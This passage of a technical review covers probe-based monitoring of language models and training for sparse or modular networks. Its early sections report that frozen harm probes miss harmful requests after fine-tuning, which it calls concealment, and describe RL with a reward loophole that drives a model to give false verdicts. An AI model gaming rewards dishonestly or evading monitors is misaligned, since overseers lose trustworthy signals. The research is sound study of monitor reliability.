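In the earlier AUROC example, harmful texts score 4, 3 and 1, and harmless ones score 2, 0 and −1. The means are 2.33 apart, the pooled standard deviation is 1.53, and d′ is also 1.53. Like the AUROC, d′ doesn't change when both groups shift equally. If the gap between the means halves and the spread stays the same, retention is 0.5.

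They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the chat template, the fixed text that follows the request and marks the start of the model's turn. The model computes the first word of its answer at the template's last token.

At the request's last token, the frozen probe worked as well as before. Its AUROC was at least 0.9987 in all 138 versions, and retention ranged from 0.97 to 1.13. The activations had moved, and in versions with weakened refusal the median shift was about half the distance between the harmful and harmless averages. But harmful and harmless requests remained separated along the probe's direction.

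At the template's last token, median retention was 0.38 where refusal had weakened and 0.87 where it had held. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while harmless ones stayed where they were. With its old threshold, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusal, compared with at most 3% at the request's last token. The probe also still ranked requests correctly at the template's last token, with an AUROC of at least 0.981. Across all 138 versions, retention at that token fell as harmful compliance rose, with a Spearman rank correlation of −0.87.

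| Median retention | Request, refusal weakened | Request, refusal held | Template, refusal weakened | Template, refusal held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen linear probe | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Refit linear probe | 1.03 | 1.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Frozen nonlinear probe | 1.02 | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Frozen linear probe, requests from new sources | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Frozen linear probe for request length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

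The refit probe recovered a little under half of the separation that the frozen probe lost at the template's last token. That part of the loss came from a change in how the activations encode the information, and a linear probe could not recover the rest. The readout for request length, which is unrelated to harm, also weakened at this token, so fine-tuning on answers evidently disturbs readouts where answers begin, whatever the probe is for. But the harm readout followed refusal much more closely. Within each of the eight models, every version with weakened refusal retained less of the harm readout than every version whose refusal had held.

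Someone who read only the template's last token might conclude that fine-tuning had eroded the distinction between harmful and harmless requests, while someone who read only the request's last token might conclude that nothing relevant had changed. The two probes were trained on the same labels but detected different things. Cao and colleagues tested them on harmless requests that sound harmful, which chat models tend to refuse. The template probe flagged 47% to 83% of these, and the request probe flagged 1% to 6%. The template probe seems to track whether the model is inclined to refuse, while the request probe more closely tracks what the user asked for. Researchers who study a penalty by reading only one token could therefore mistake a change in what the model is about to do for a loss in what it can recognise.

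The template probe result also meets the definition of concealment, because harmful compliance rose while the probe's reading of harmful requests fell. This happened even though nobody had trained against the probe. The drift was largest for the requests that a model went on to answer, which are the most important ones for a monitor to catch.

The readout also changed early. In runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention at the template's last token was already 0.50 after 25 of the 200 steps, when compliance had risen by 9 of the 22 points it would eventually gain. This doesn't show that one caused the other, and Cao and colleagues don't claim that it did. Their near-perfect AUROC is also partly due to the test set, whose harmful and harmless requests came from different sources. On requests from new sources, the probes were weaker even in the original models, and the request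 readout lost some of its separation between harmful and harmless requests.

### Reinforcement learning that rewards false verdicts

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found a similar shift after reinforcement learning. They gave a 3-billion-parameter model logic puzzles made of facts, rules and a goal. The model had to say whether the goal followed and support its verdict with a proof if it did, or a full list of everything that did follow if it didn't. They deliberately left a loophole in the reward. The verdict "derivable" earned 0.6 even without a valid proof, but "underivable" earned its reward r only if a checker accepted the list.

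When a goal was underivable, the false verdict always received a reward of 0.6. The honest verdict received r with probability p, the model's success rate at writing valid lists, which was 0.77 before training. With r = 0.621, the honest verdict's average reward was therefore 0.48 at the start of training. In one such run, the model gave the honest verdict on 85% of underivable puzzles at step 20 but on 1% by step 40.

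Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe at the last token of the prompt. It distinguished derivable from underivable puzzles with 99% accuracy. They then applied the probe unchanged to ten models that had collapsed into false verdicts. Its AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.99, so it still ranked most underivable puzzles below derivable ones.

The original cutoff worked much worse, and the probe's overall accuracy fell to between 51% and 73%. The probe called a puzzle derivable if it scored above zero, but the average score of underivable puzzles had risen to between +2 and +13, so the probe called 55% to 98% of them derivable. Derivable puzzles still scored higher, averaging between +22 and +27, and a refit probe was right 97.5% to 98.8% of the time.

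A developer using the old probe as a lie detector would have found that its output matched most of the model's false verdicts. The reward didn't depend on the probe, so evasion can't explain the shift. Reinforcement learning in general can't explain it either, because the probe stayed 91% to 99.6% accurate at its original cutoff in runs that started from the same model and ended honest. The shift may come from where the probe reads. It reads the last token of the prompt, just before the verdict, so it may have picked up the answer the model was about to give as well as the truth about the puzzle. The experiment covers one small model and a synthetic task, and it doesn't test whether the model still used the information the probe recovered.

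### Why penalty studies need an unpenalised control

The threshold can shift while the ranking stays intact after training with a probe penalty, harmful fine-tuning, ordinary fine-tuning or training with a badly designed reward. A researcher who compares a penalised model only with the original can't tell how much of the shift the penalty caused. The study also needs a control run with the same starting model, data and number of steps, but with λ set to zero. If a frozen probe missed 45% of harmful requests after penalised training and 39% after the control run, the penalty would account for about 6 percentage points.

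The refit probe needs the same comparison with a control. When benign fine-tuning with no penalty on the activations weakened refusal, even the refit probe kept a median of only 67% of the original separation at the template's last token. Without a control, a similar loss after penalised training could be mistaken for evidence that the penalty destroyed information.

Researchers need more than one control run, because runs that differed only in their random seed in Cao and colleagues' experiments ended with rates of harmful compliance that differed by a median of 5 points, and in one case by 26. Readouts near the start of the answer also change with behaviour, so a penalised model that complies less than its control may score differently for that reason alone. Researchers can check for this by comparing the penalised model with a control run or checkpoint that has a similar rate of compliance.

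## Weight and attention sparsity

Researchers can train a network to use fewer connections, either by forcing most of its weights to zero or by limiting how many earlier tokens each token attends to. They usually do this to make circuits easier to trace, so the training isn't aimed at any monitor. But the resulting network differs from the dense one they would otherwise have trained, so findings about its circuits apply to the dense network only if the two compute in similar ways.

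### Training with few nonzero weights

At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code while keeping almost all the weights at zero. Training starts with a dense network and uses ordinary AdamW, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay. After every step, the program keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. If it could keep only two of the entries 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and 0.02, it would keep 0.9 and 0.3. It keeps the same fraction of entries in every matrix and lowers that fraction steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

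A zeroed weight can become nonzero again because AdamW still computes an update for every entry. If it grows large enough in one step, it replaces a smaller nonzero weight. Gao and colleagues also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the network, because a little activation sparsity helped.

A fixed budget of nonzero weights is a constraint, so the induced penalty on a function is zero if some weight setting within the budget computes it and infinite otherwise. Tightening the budget rules out some functions and removes most of the freedom to rearrange how the network computes the rest. Reordering neurons keeps the zeros, but rotating the residual stream generally fills them in. For example, rotating a row of weights (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). The budget therefore favors keeping a concept on a single coordinate, a pressure that is absent in a dense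 network.

Superposition is the other reason for acting on the weights. When features' directions overlap, a dense network ends up with connections between unrelated features. Researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series on the internals of language models, call these connections interference weights and hope to remove them from dense models. Gao argues in the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that weight sparsity is the most straightforward way to be sure they are absent, but that it makes models very expensive to train.

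### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens in a piece of Python. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quote that opened it, single or double. In another, it has to choose whether to close a list with one bracket or two.

For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They divided the model into nodes, which are single neurons, attention channels, and the points where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Each node i has an adjustable number τ_i, and the search replaces its activation x_i with

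H(τ_i) · x_i + (1 − H(τ_i)) · mean_i

where H is 1 for a positive number and 0 for a negative one, and mean_i is the node's average activation over the training text. A deleted node is therefore frozen at its average, which is called mean ablation. The same nodes stay or go for every prompt and every token.

Gradient descent then adjusts the τ values, with the model's weights fixed, to lower

L_task + k · (number of nodes kept)

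H is flat everywhere except at zero, which leaves gradient descent no slope to follow, so the search uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. The program then keeps just enough nodes to reach a task loss of 0.15, at which the circuit typically gives the right token a probability of about 86%.

Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with a similar loss on the training text. The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP respond to an opening quote. One fires for both single and double quotes, and the other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines which type of quote closes it.

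Two tests support such circuits. Freezing everything outside the circuit left the task loss at its target, so the circuit was sufficient for the task. It was also necessary, since freezing only the circuit badly damaged performance. Results were messier on harder tasks. The six main channels of the bracket-counting circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues doubted that anyone could trace it without using examples of the task to narrow the search.

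Making a model sparser while keeping its total number of weights fixed made its circuits smaller and easier to interpret, but raised its loss on the training text. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights improved both circuit size and loss, because a wider model allows a better choice of connections and has fewer of them per neuron. Even so, Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, partly because graphics chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse training from scratch ever to produce a frontier model.

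Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights across the whole range of training text, without choosing a task. They set one weight to zero, found the places in the text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short Python function describing those places. They then tested the function on new text. It passed if restoring the weight only where the function applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%.

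By the strictest count, 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models passed the test. In a pair of models trained on short stories, 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model, 0.4% passed. Sparse training helped, but about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model still had no reliable short description of when they matter. The test also doesn't cover what a weight does when it matters, which a full account would have to include.

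### Comparing sparse and dense models

The best evidence that sparse and dense models work alike is a failure they share. In the sparse model's bracket-counting circuit, an attention head detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the tokens so far. A later head compares this average with a threshold to decide whether the list is nested. The same number of brackets gives a lower average in a longer text, so two opening brackets average 0.1 over 20 tokens but 0.01 over 200. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would therefore mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and the unpruned model did. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

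A shared mistake is stronger evidence of a shared circuit than a shared success is, since any competent model will close most brackets correctly. But it does not establish that the models share a circuit. Attention always computes a weighted average, so any transformer is prone to dilution, and the dense models could be averaging some other signal.

Gao and colleagues also compared losses token by token and found that sparse and dense models had high losses on largely the same tokens. The correlation was about as strong as between two dense models trained from different random seeds. A sparse model is therefore roughly as good a substitute for a particular dense model as a second training run would be, although two training runs don't compute the same function.

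The 16-fold figure also compares separately trained models. Their functions may differ even though their average losses are similar, so the comparison doesn't show that sparsity reorganizes a model without changing its function. If developers instead hold the size fixed and make the model sparser, its loss rises, so its function must have changed.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a dense layer to imitate one with sparse activations, and each dense neuron ended up mixing about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons. This is some evidence that a dense network can be a compressed version of a sparse one, at least when researchers train it to be.

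### Whether the pruned circuit is what the model uses

A pruned circuit may compute a different function from the sparse model it came from. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated Gao and colleagues' experiments on two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, with a weaker and less consistent advantage on the third. But the circuits sometimes worked in ways that the full model did not.

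One task was to choose a pronoun in sentences such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her". The right pronoun matches the gender of the first name. During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also use a shortcut and choose the pronoun that didn't match the second name. When Drori tested sentences in which both names had the same gender, the full model still chose correctly 81% of the time, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut alone. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on the same-gender sentences, because pruning had kept only the shortcut.

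In another test, Drori pruned a model for an absurd task, continuing a sentence about a man with "is" and a sentence about a woman with "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing "he" or "she". Pruning can therefore create a new behaviour just by removing parts of a model. It also changed the meaning of some nodes. For example, one node responded positively to male names in the full model but negatively to female names in the pruned circuit.

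Normalisation makes this easier. Removing most nodes shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation step scales it up more than it does in the full model. This scaling turns a weak push towards the right answer into a strong one. When Drori fixed the scaling at the full model's values, the circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss.

Drori mostly replaced deleted nodes with zero, whereas Gao and colleagues used the mean. Drori thinks the mean might have given more faithful circuits, with about 100 more nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues' necessity test also gives some protection against unfaithful circuits, since removing a circuit that the model never used would do little harm. But the test can't detect a missing part, which was the problem with the pronoun circuits. A reply to Drori's post suggests a stricter test in which an adversary chooses which discarded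 nodes to switch back on, so that a circuit passes only if it works regardless of which ones are on.

As Drori points out, these results count against the pruning method but leave open whether sparse training itself is useful. An auditor who inspected only a pruned circuit could approve a mechanism that the model doesn't rely on and overlook the one it does.

### Bridges to a particular dense model

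To learn about a dense model that already exists, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it and joined the two with *bridges*. There is a bridge before each attention block and each MLP. It has an encoder f_i, which translates the dense model's activations d_i into the sparse model's, and a decoder g_i, which translates the sparse model's activations s_i back. In addition to the usual loss on text, training lowers the translation errors

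NMSE(f_i(d_i), s_i) + NMSE(g_i(s_i), d_i)

where NMSE is the squared error divided by the size of the target. This alone would align the activations without ensuring that the later layers use them in the same way. So training also runs hybrids of the two models. One hybrid uses the dense model up to block i, translates its activations and finishes with the sparse model. Another starts with the sparse model and finishes with the dense one. For both, training lowers the KL divergence from the original dense model's output.

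If all these errors were zero on every input, the sparse model would compute the dense model's function in a different layout, with a translation at every depth. The published evidence is much more limited. Gao and colleagues took a four-layer dense model and hand-picked one channel in each of two sparse models bridged to it. One channel encoded whether a string had opened with a single or double quote. When they changed its value from double to single, translated the change and added it to the dense model's activations, the dense model's probability of writing a single quote rose steeply. The other channel helped determine whether a line should end in a colon, and changing it had a weaker effect.

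Such edits can't show that the dense model normally uses the translated directions. The bridges also compare the models only between blocks, so a dense block could reach the same result by different steps. The hybrids switch between models only once, so for a four-layer model with eight blocks, training covers only a few of the 256 possible combinations of sparse and dense blocks. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary and suggest bridging a model on a narrow but important set of texts, such as those involving deception or refusal, which would take less compute than covering everything the model can do.

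*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to start from an existing model that takes less compute. The method replaces a weight matrix W with a product A · B of two sparse matrices, chosen so that the product gives nearly the same outputs as W on typical activations. Each coordinate between A and B connects a few inputs to a few outputs, and researchers can remove it individually.

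Replacing one matrix this way did little damage. Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small caused the errors to accumulate, and the loss was 3.90. Fine-tuning the nonzero entries lowered it to 3.44. A model trained sparse from scratch, with the same 26.77 million nonzero weights, reached 3.45 but needed about 140 times as much text. Its circuits were similar in quality to the fine-tuned model's on two tasks, but on two others, removing them barely hurt its performance. Both models were only about 68% sparse, far below the 99.9% of Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.

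The fine-tuning had no term for staying close to GPT-2, so the replacement's predictions may have drifted from GPT-2's. A control experiment is more informative about layout because it left the function unchanged. In it, Yan and colleagues split one matrix into two dense factors that reproduced it exactly. The resulting circuits needed more edges than the sparse ones, so rewriting the matrix wasn't enough to make the circuits small. Small circuits required sparse connections, which introduced some error.

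### Sparse attention with a limit on loss

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, also start from a trained model, but they cut links between tokens and leave the weight matrices dense. In ordinary attention, each token gives every earlier token a positive attention weight. Draye and colleagues multiply the weight that token i gives to token j by a gate A_ij, which is 1 with probability σ(q_i · k_j) and otherwise 0, which removes the link. Here q_i and k_j are the query and key vectors that the head already computes, and the sigmoid σ converts their dot product into a probability.

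Training minimises the expected number of open gates, subject to a limit on the loss:

minimise Σ_ℓ E|A_ℓ| subject to CE ≤ τ

where |A_ℓ| counts the open gates in layer ℓ, CE is the average loss in predicting the next token, and τ is a target close to the original model's loss. In practice, training alternates between two updates to

Σ_ℓ E|A_ℓ| + λ · (CE − τ)

Training adjusts the weights to lower this total and adjusts λ to raise it. Here λ multiplies the task loss instead of the penalty. When the loss is above the target, λ grows and training focuses more on prediction; when the loss is below the target, λ shrinks and training cuts more links. The developers can therefore choose how much loss to accept instead of guessing how strong the penalty should be.

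Draye and colleagues applied this to GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and to OLMo-7B, with 7 billion.

| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Attention links left open | 0.22% | 0.44% |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their targets. To find circuits, Draye and colleagues ranked heads and links by how much the answer changed when they replaced each one's activations with those from an altered prompt. They then counted how many they had to keep to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. The sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. Sparse GPT-2 needed 9 heads to copy a letter from earlier in a sequence, compared with 61 for the original. The reduction in heads is more informative than the reduction in links, because the penalty is on the number of links and would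 be expected to reduce links in any circuit.

Barez and colleagues take the preserved performance as a sign that many attention patterns may be redundant noise. If training had only removed noise, the surviving links should mostly be ones that were already strong. Draye and colleagues checked this in GPT-2. The most important heads in the sparse and original models overlapped by 40% to 50%. The links in each sparse head overlapped with the strongest links in the corresponding original head by only 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. They conclude that training reorganised the computation rather than simply trimming it. The original GPT-2 also directs much of its attention in later layers to the start-of-text token, while the sparse version does so very little after the first few layers. A monitor that uses attention patterns would need refitting, and a probe fitted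 to the original activations would need the frozen and refit comparison before anyone relied on it.

The evidence about outputs is mainly averages. The sparse OLMo scored close to the original on standard benchmarks. The sparse and dense versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model were about equally good at finding a fact in a long text (0.919 and 0.918 on one test, 0.922 and 0.925 on another). Draye and colleagues also trained the sparse model with a KL term that pulls its predictions towards the original's. But the scores don't measure how many individual answers changed.

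A small rise in average loss can include large changes on a few tokens. OLMo's loss rose by about 0.04. If the rise were spread evenly, each correct token would lose about 4% of its probability, but if it all fell on one token in a hundred, those tokens would become about 55 times less likely.

### Which inputs pruning changes

Work on image classifiers shows that the damage from sparsity can be uneven. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, at each of several levels of pruning. They removed the smallest weights gradually during training, much as Gao and colleagues later did. For each test image, they compared the pruned networks' most common answer with the unpruned networks'. They also counted the classes whose accuracy changed by significantly more or less than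 the average.

| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes with an unusual change | Images with a different usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| None, but stored in 16-bit numbers | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |

At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points, but the network's usual prediction changed on 10% of the images. Accuracy rose for some classes and fell for fewer, but the drops were larger than the gains.

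The table's evidence for selective damage is in the class counts at 50% pruning and above and the image counts at 70% and above. The smaller counts are less reliable. Storing weights as 16-bit numbers barely alters a network, yet 2,019 images changed, more than at 30% pruning. The measure therefore seems to include around 2,000 images whose changes have little to do with pruning, perhaps because the networks came from separate training runs. Similarly, a 5% significance threshold would flag about 50 of 1,000 classes by chance.

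The affected images were already hard for unpruned networks, which classified only about 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all images. When Hooker and colleagues asked people to describe a sample, 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. The affected images were also more than twice as likely to have a wrong or inadequate label, so some of the changed answers may be no worse than the old ones. But the pattern suggests that pruning mostly weakens a network's ability to handle rare and difficult cases, and a test of average performance is least likely to detect that loss. If the same holds for language models, a sparse model could respond differently from the original to unusual harmful requests.

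The method of pruning matters too. *As easy as PIE* (2025), a study of disagreement between pruned and unpruned language models, compared seven methods that each removed half the weights. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 83.6% to between 64.5% and 83.4%, depending on the method.

A model can remain highly accurate after pruning damages one of its circuits. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that removing whole components of a transformer can either reduce a circuit's contribution to zero or invert it, so that the circuit works against the answer it used to support. Other parts of the model may compensate on ordinary tests, so the damage might appear only when the inputs change, someone attacks the model, or developers fine-tune it again.

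## Penalties that favour modular networks

Sparse training limits how many connections a network has. Modular training is also meant to control where they go, so that the network divides into groups of neurons that researchers can study one at a time. A network has *structural modularity* if it has many connections within groups and few between them. It has *functional modularity* if each group does a job that people can name, such as recognising trucks. Auditors want functional modularity because they learn little from inspecting or switching off a group that has no specific job. Most penalties act on structural modularity, which a program can calculate from the weights alone.

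Structural modularity doesn't guarantee functional modularity. Suppose we duplicate all of a network's hidden neurons and halve the weights from both the originals and the copies to the output. No connections join the two sets of neurons, and their contributions add up to the original output on every input. The structure is perfectly modular, but both sets perform the same computation. A network with enough spare neurons can therefore satisfy a penalty on connections between groups without changing its function or giving the groups different tasks.

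Functional groups can also exist without matching spatial groups. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves, on 20 simple tasks modelled on animal experiments. They grouped the neurons by the tasks each one responded to and looked at where the groups lay on a 20-by-20 grid. Neurons in the same group were no closer together than in a random shuffle unless training had penalised long connections.

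### Connection costs

The idea of a connection cost comes from biology, where nerve fibres take up space and use energy. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested whether penalising connections could produce modules by itself. They evolved small networks to take eight pixels as input and detect whether certain patterns appeared on both the left and right halves. Selection favoured accuracy alone in 50 trials, and both accuracy and a low sum of squared connection lengths in another 50.

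After 25,000 generations, the networks with a connection cost were slightly more accurate than the others and had a higher modularity score, 0.42 compared with 0.18. The score compares the number of connections inside groups with the number expected by chance. The left and right inputs fell into separate groups in 56% of trials with the cost and in none without it. However, only 39% of the trials with the cost produced a pair of neurons that perfectly solved the left and right halves of the problem. The cost also increased structural modularity on a task that needed all eight pixels at once and could not be divided into separate parts.

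Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, turned the connection cost into a penalty for gradient descent. Their method, brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), gives every neuron a position. The neurons of each layer sit in a row, at positions x between 0 and 1, and neighbouring rows are a distance y apart. A connection from neuron j to neuron k in the next row has length

d_jk = A · |x_j − x_k| + y

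and training minimises

L_task + λ · Σ d_jk · |w_jk|

where the sum runs over all connections, and a similar term covers the offsets. If A is zero, all connections have the same length and this is an ordinary L1 penalty, which favours sparsity. A larger A makes sideways connections more expensive.

Gradient descent can shrink a long connection but can't move a neuron. So every 200 steps, the program takes the neurons with the largest total weights and tries swapping each one with the others in its row. If any swap lowers the penalty, the program makes the one that lowers it most.

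For example, suppose a layer has two ReLU neurons, P at x = 0 and Q at x = 1, with one input and one output at each of the same two positions. With A = 2 and y = 0.1, a straight connection has length 0.1 and a diagonal one has length 2.1. P is connected to the right-hand input with weight 3 and to the right-hand output with weight 1. Q is connected to the left-hand input with weight 2 and to the left-hand output with weight 1. All four connections are diagonal, so the penalty is 2.1 × (3 + 1 + 2 + 1) = 14.7. If P and Q swap places and keep their connections, all four become straight and the penalty falls to 0.7.

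The swap only reorders neurons, so it moves the computation without changing it. Rescaling each neuron until its incoming and outgoing weights are equal would lower the penalty a little further, to about 0.63. That is the lowest penalty a network with two hidden neurons can have while computing this function, so gradient descent can go lower only by changing the function, for example by reducing the slopes of 3 and 2.

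BIMT changed the functions that Liu and colleagues' networks learned. Accuracy stayed at 100% on three small classification tasks but fell from 98.5% to 98.0% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On four tasks with numerical answers, the loss remained small, but the increases ranged from 28% to about 11-fold.

Some of the resulting modules had clear functions. In one task, one output depended only on inputs 2 and 4 and the other only on inputs 1 and 3, and the network split into two matching halves. The modules' functions were less clear for addition modulo 59, where sums wrap around to 0 at 59. The network formed three parallel modules, and removing any one cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting, but removing one module should have done little damage if each could do the addition alone, so the modules seem to hold parts of a shared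 computation.

Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether BIMT makes circuits easier for a program to find. The program compared digits such as 8 and 3 to find neurons in an MNIST classifier that detect circles, and it also looked for neurons that detect straight lines. The output gap in the table is the distance between the circuit's output scores and the full network's, so lower is better.

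| Training | Output gap, circles | Output gap, lines | Circuit sparsity, circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 | 86.4% |
| L1 penalty | 2.34 | 1.38 | 95.5% |
| BIMT | 1.27 | 1.33 | 98.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the L1 penalty alone, without distance or swapping. For straight lines, the difference between L1 and BIMT was well within the margin of error. The gap also isn't adjusted for the overall size of the output scores, which a penalty on weights might reduce. BIMT shortened the search for circles only from 95.4 to 93.8 seconds, while swapping increased training memory by about half. The evidence that modularity helps circuit discovery more than sparsity alone does is therefore weak, and comes from one small type of network.

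### Clusterability

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measured structural modularity without giving neurons positions. They treated the network as a graph in which the absolute value of each weight is the strength of a link. If the neurons fall into groups X_1 to X_k, the *normalised cut*, or n-cut, is

n-cut = Σ W(X_i, rest) / vol(X_i)

Here W(X_i, rest) is the total strength of the links that leave group i. The volume, vol(X_i), is the sum of the link strengths at each neuron in the group, so links inside the group count twice. Suppose each of two groups has one internal link of strength 4, and two links of strength 1 run between the groups. Each group's volume is 2 × 4 + 2 = 10, so the n-cut is 2/10 + 2/10 = 0.4. A lower value means the groups are more separate.

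Finding the grouping with the lowest n-cut is too slow for large graphs, so Filan and colleagues approximated it using the normalised Laplacian, a matrix built from the link strengths. This matrix has one zero eigenvalue for each disconnected piece of the graph, so if its fourth-smallest eigenvalue is close to zero, the graph nearly splits into four pieces. They penalised the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues, which gradient descent can lower during training.

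They also compared each network with copies whose weights they had randomly shuffled within each layer. Shuffling preserves the number of zeros and the sizes of the other weights but destroys their arrangement. Each row of the table averages results from ten small networks trained on shrunken MNIST images, with the n-cut measured for 12 groups.

| Eigenvalue penalty | Pruning | N-cut | N-cut after shuffling | Test accuracy |
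|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10.02 | 10.04 | 95.7% |
| No | Yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 93.4% |
| Yes | No | 8.93 | 8.14 | 95.9% |
| Yes | Yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 89.6% |

Filan and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as small. Without pruning, the penalty did not reduce accuracy, but the penalised networks were on average less clusterable than their shuffled copies. The lower n-cut therefore came from the mix of weight sizes, not a modular arrangement. With pruning, the arrangement did contribute. Seven of the ten networks were more clusterable than all 50 of their shuffled copies, but they were 3.8 percentage points less accurate than networks trained with pruning alone.

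Shuffling also shows how much of the clustering in ordinary pruned networks comes from sparsity. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which its authors have since marked as superseded, examined networks after pruning had removed 90% of their weights. With four groups, untrained networks had n-cuts of about 2.3 to 2.45. Pruned MNIST classifiers averaged 2.00, and their shuffled copies averaged 2.04. About nine-tenths of the drop from the middle of the untrained range persisted after shuffling, so that part came from the number and sizes of the remaining weights. The share was about three-quarters for classifiers of clothing images, and a little over half when their training also used dropout, which switches off random neurons at each step.

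The rest of the drop seems to depend on learning. Networks trained on random images with random labels that they could not learn were no more clusterable after pruning than their shuffled copies. When the random set was small enough for the networks to memorise, all ten were more clusterable than every shuffled copy. The researchers warned that their work gave almost no understanding of what any particular module did.

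### Modular training since 2025

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, use a simpler penalty. They assign the neurons on each side of a weight matrix to groups before training and then maximise

C = (sum of squared weights within groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

by subtracting λ · C from the loss. The initial assignment can be arbitrary because neurons can be reordered freely. With two groups, a random assignment gives a C of about 0.5, and the best grouping their algorithm found in an ordinary image classifier gave only about 0.6. With the penalty, a one-layer transformer learned modular addition completely while C reached 1 in every part of the model.

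This version also reported functional modularity. In an image classifier with four groups, one group could recognise deer on its own, and the others could not recognise deer without it. But in a revised abstract, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues report that the clustered models form smaller circuits but do not show more task specialisation. The revised work covers image classifiers, modular addition and the GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma families of language models. In July 2025, Golechha withdrew the workshop paper that preceded this one, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024).

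The revised result is expected given the example of the two copies, since the penalty can separate groups without giving them different jobs. The circuits are smaller partly because separating the groups removes weights. With four equal groups and no weights between them, three-quarters of a weight matrix's entries are zero, so a circuit can use at most the remaining quarter.

In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle adapted BIMT to reinforcement learning, and functional modules did emerge. The networks controlled agents that moved around small grids, either to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles or to find the right key. The researchers penalised long connections and periodically swapped neurons during training, then pruned the networks and trained them further without the penalty. A program identified groups of neurons with strong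 internal connections and correlated activations.

The groups matched the directions of movement. To disable a group, Soligo and colleagues replaced all its parameters with −50. This cut forward and backward moves by 83% in one network, and up and down moves by 95% in another. With a weaker penalty, the groups were less independent. Disabling one cut up and down moves by 91%, but disabling the other cut left and right moves by only 42%. The tasks probably helped the groups separate, since moving along one axis is largely separate from moving along another. Clune and colleagues' pattern task also had separate left and right halves.

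The penalty also changed the agents' behaviour. By the time modules appeared, the average success rate had fallen by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle tasks and by 0.8% in the key task. As the penalty grew stronger, the networks weighted the position of the goal more heavily relative to the obstacles. An auditor might find such a network easier to read, but would be learning how a less careful agent works.

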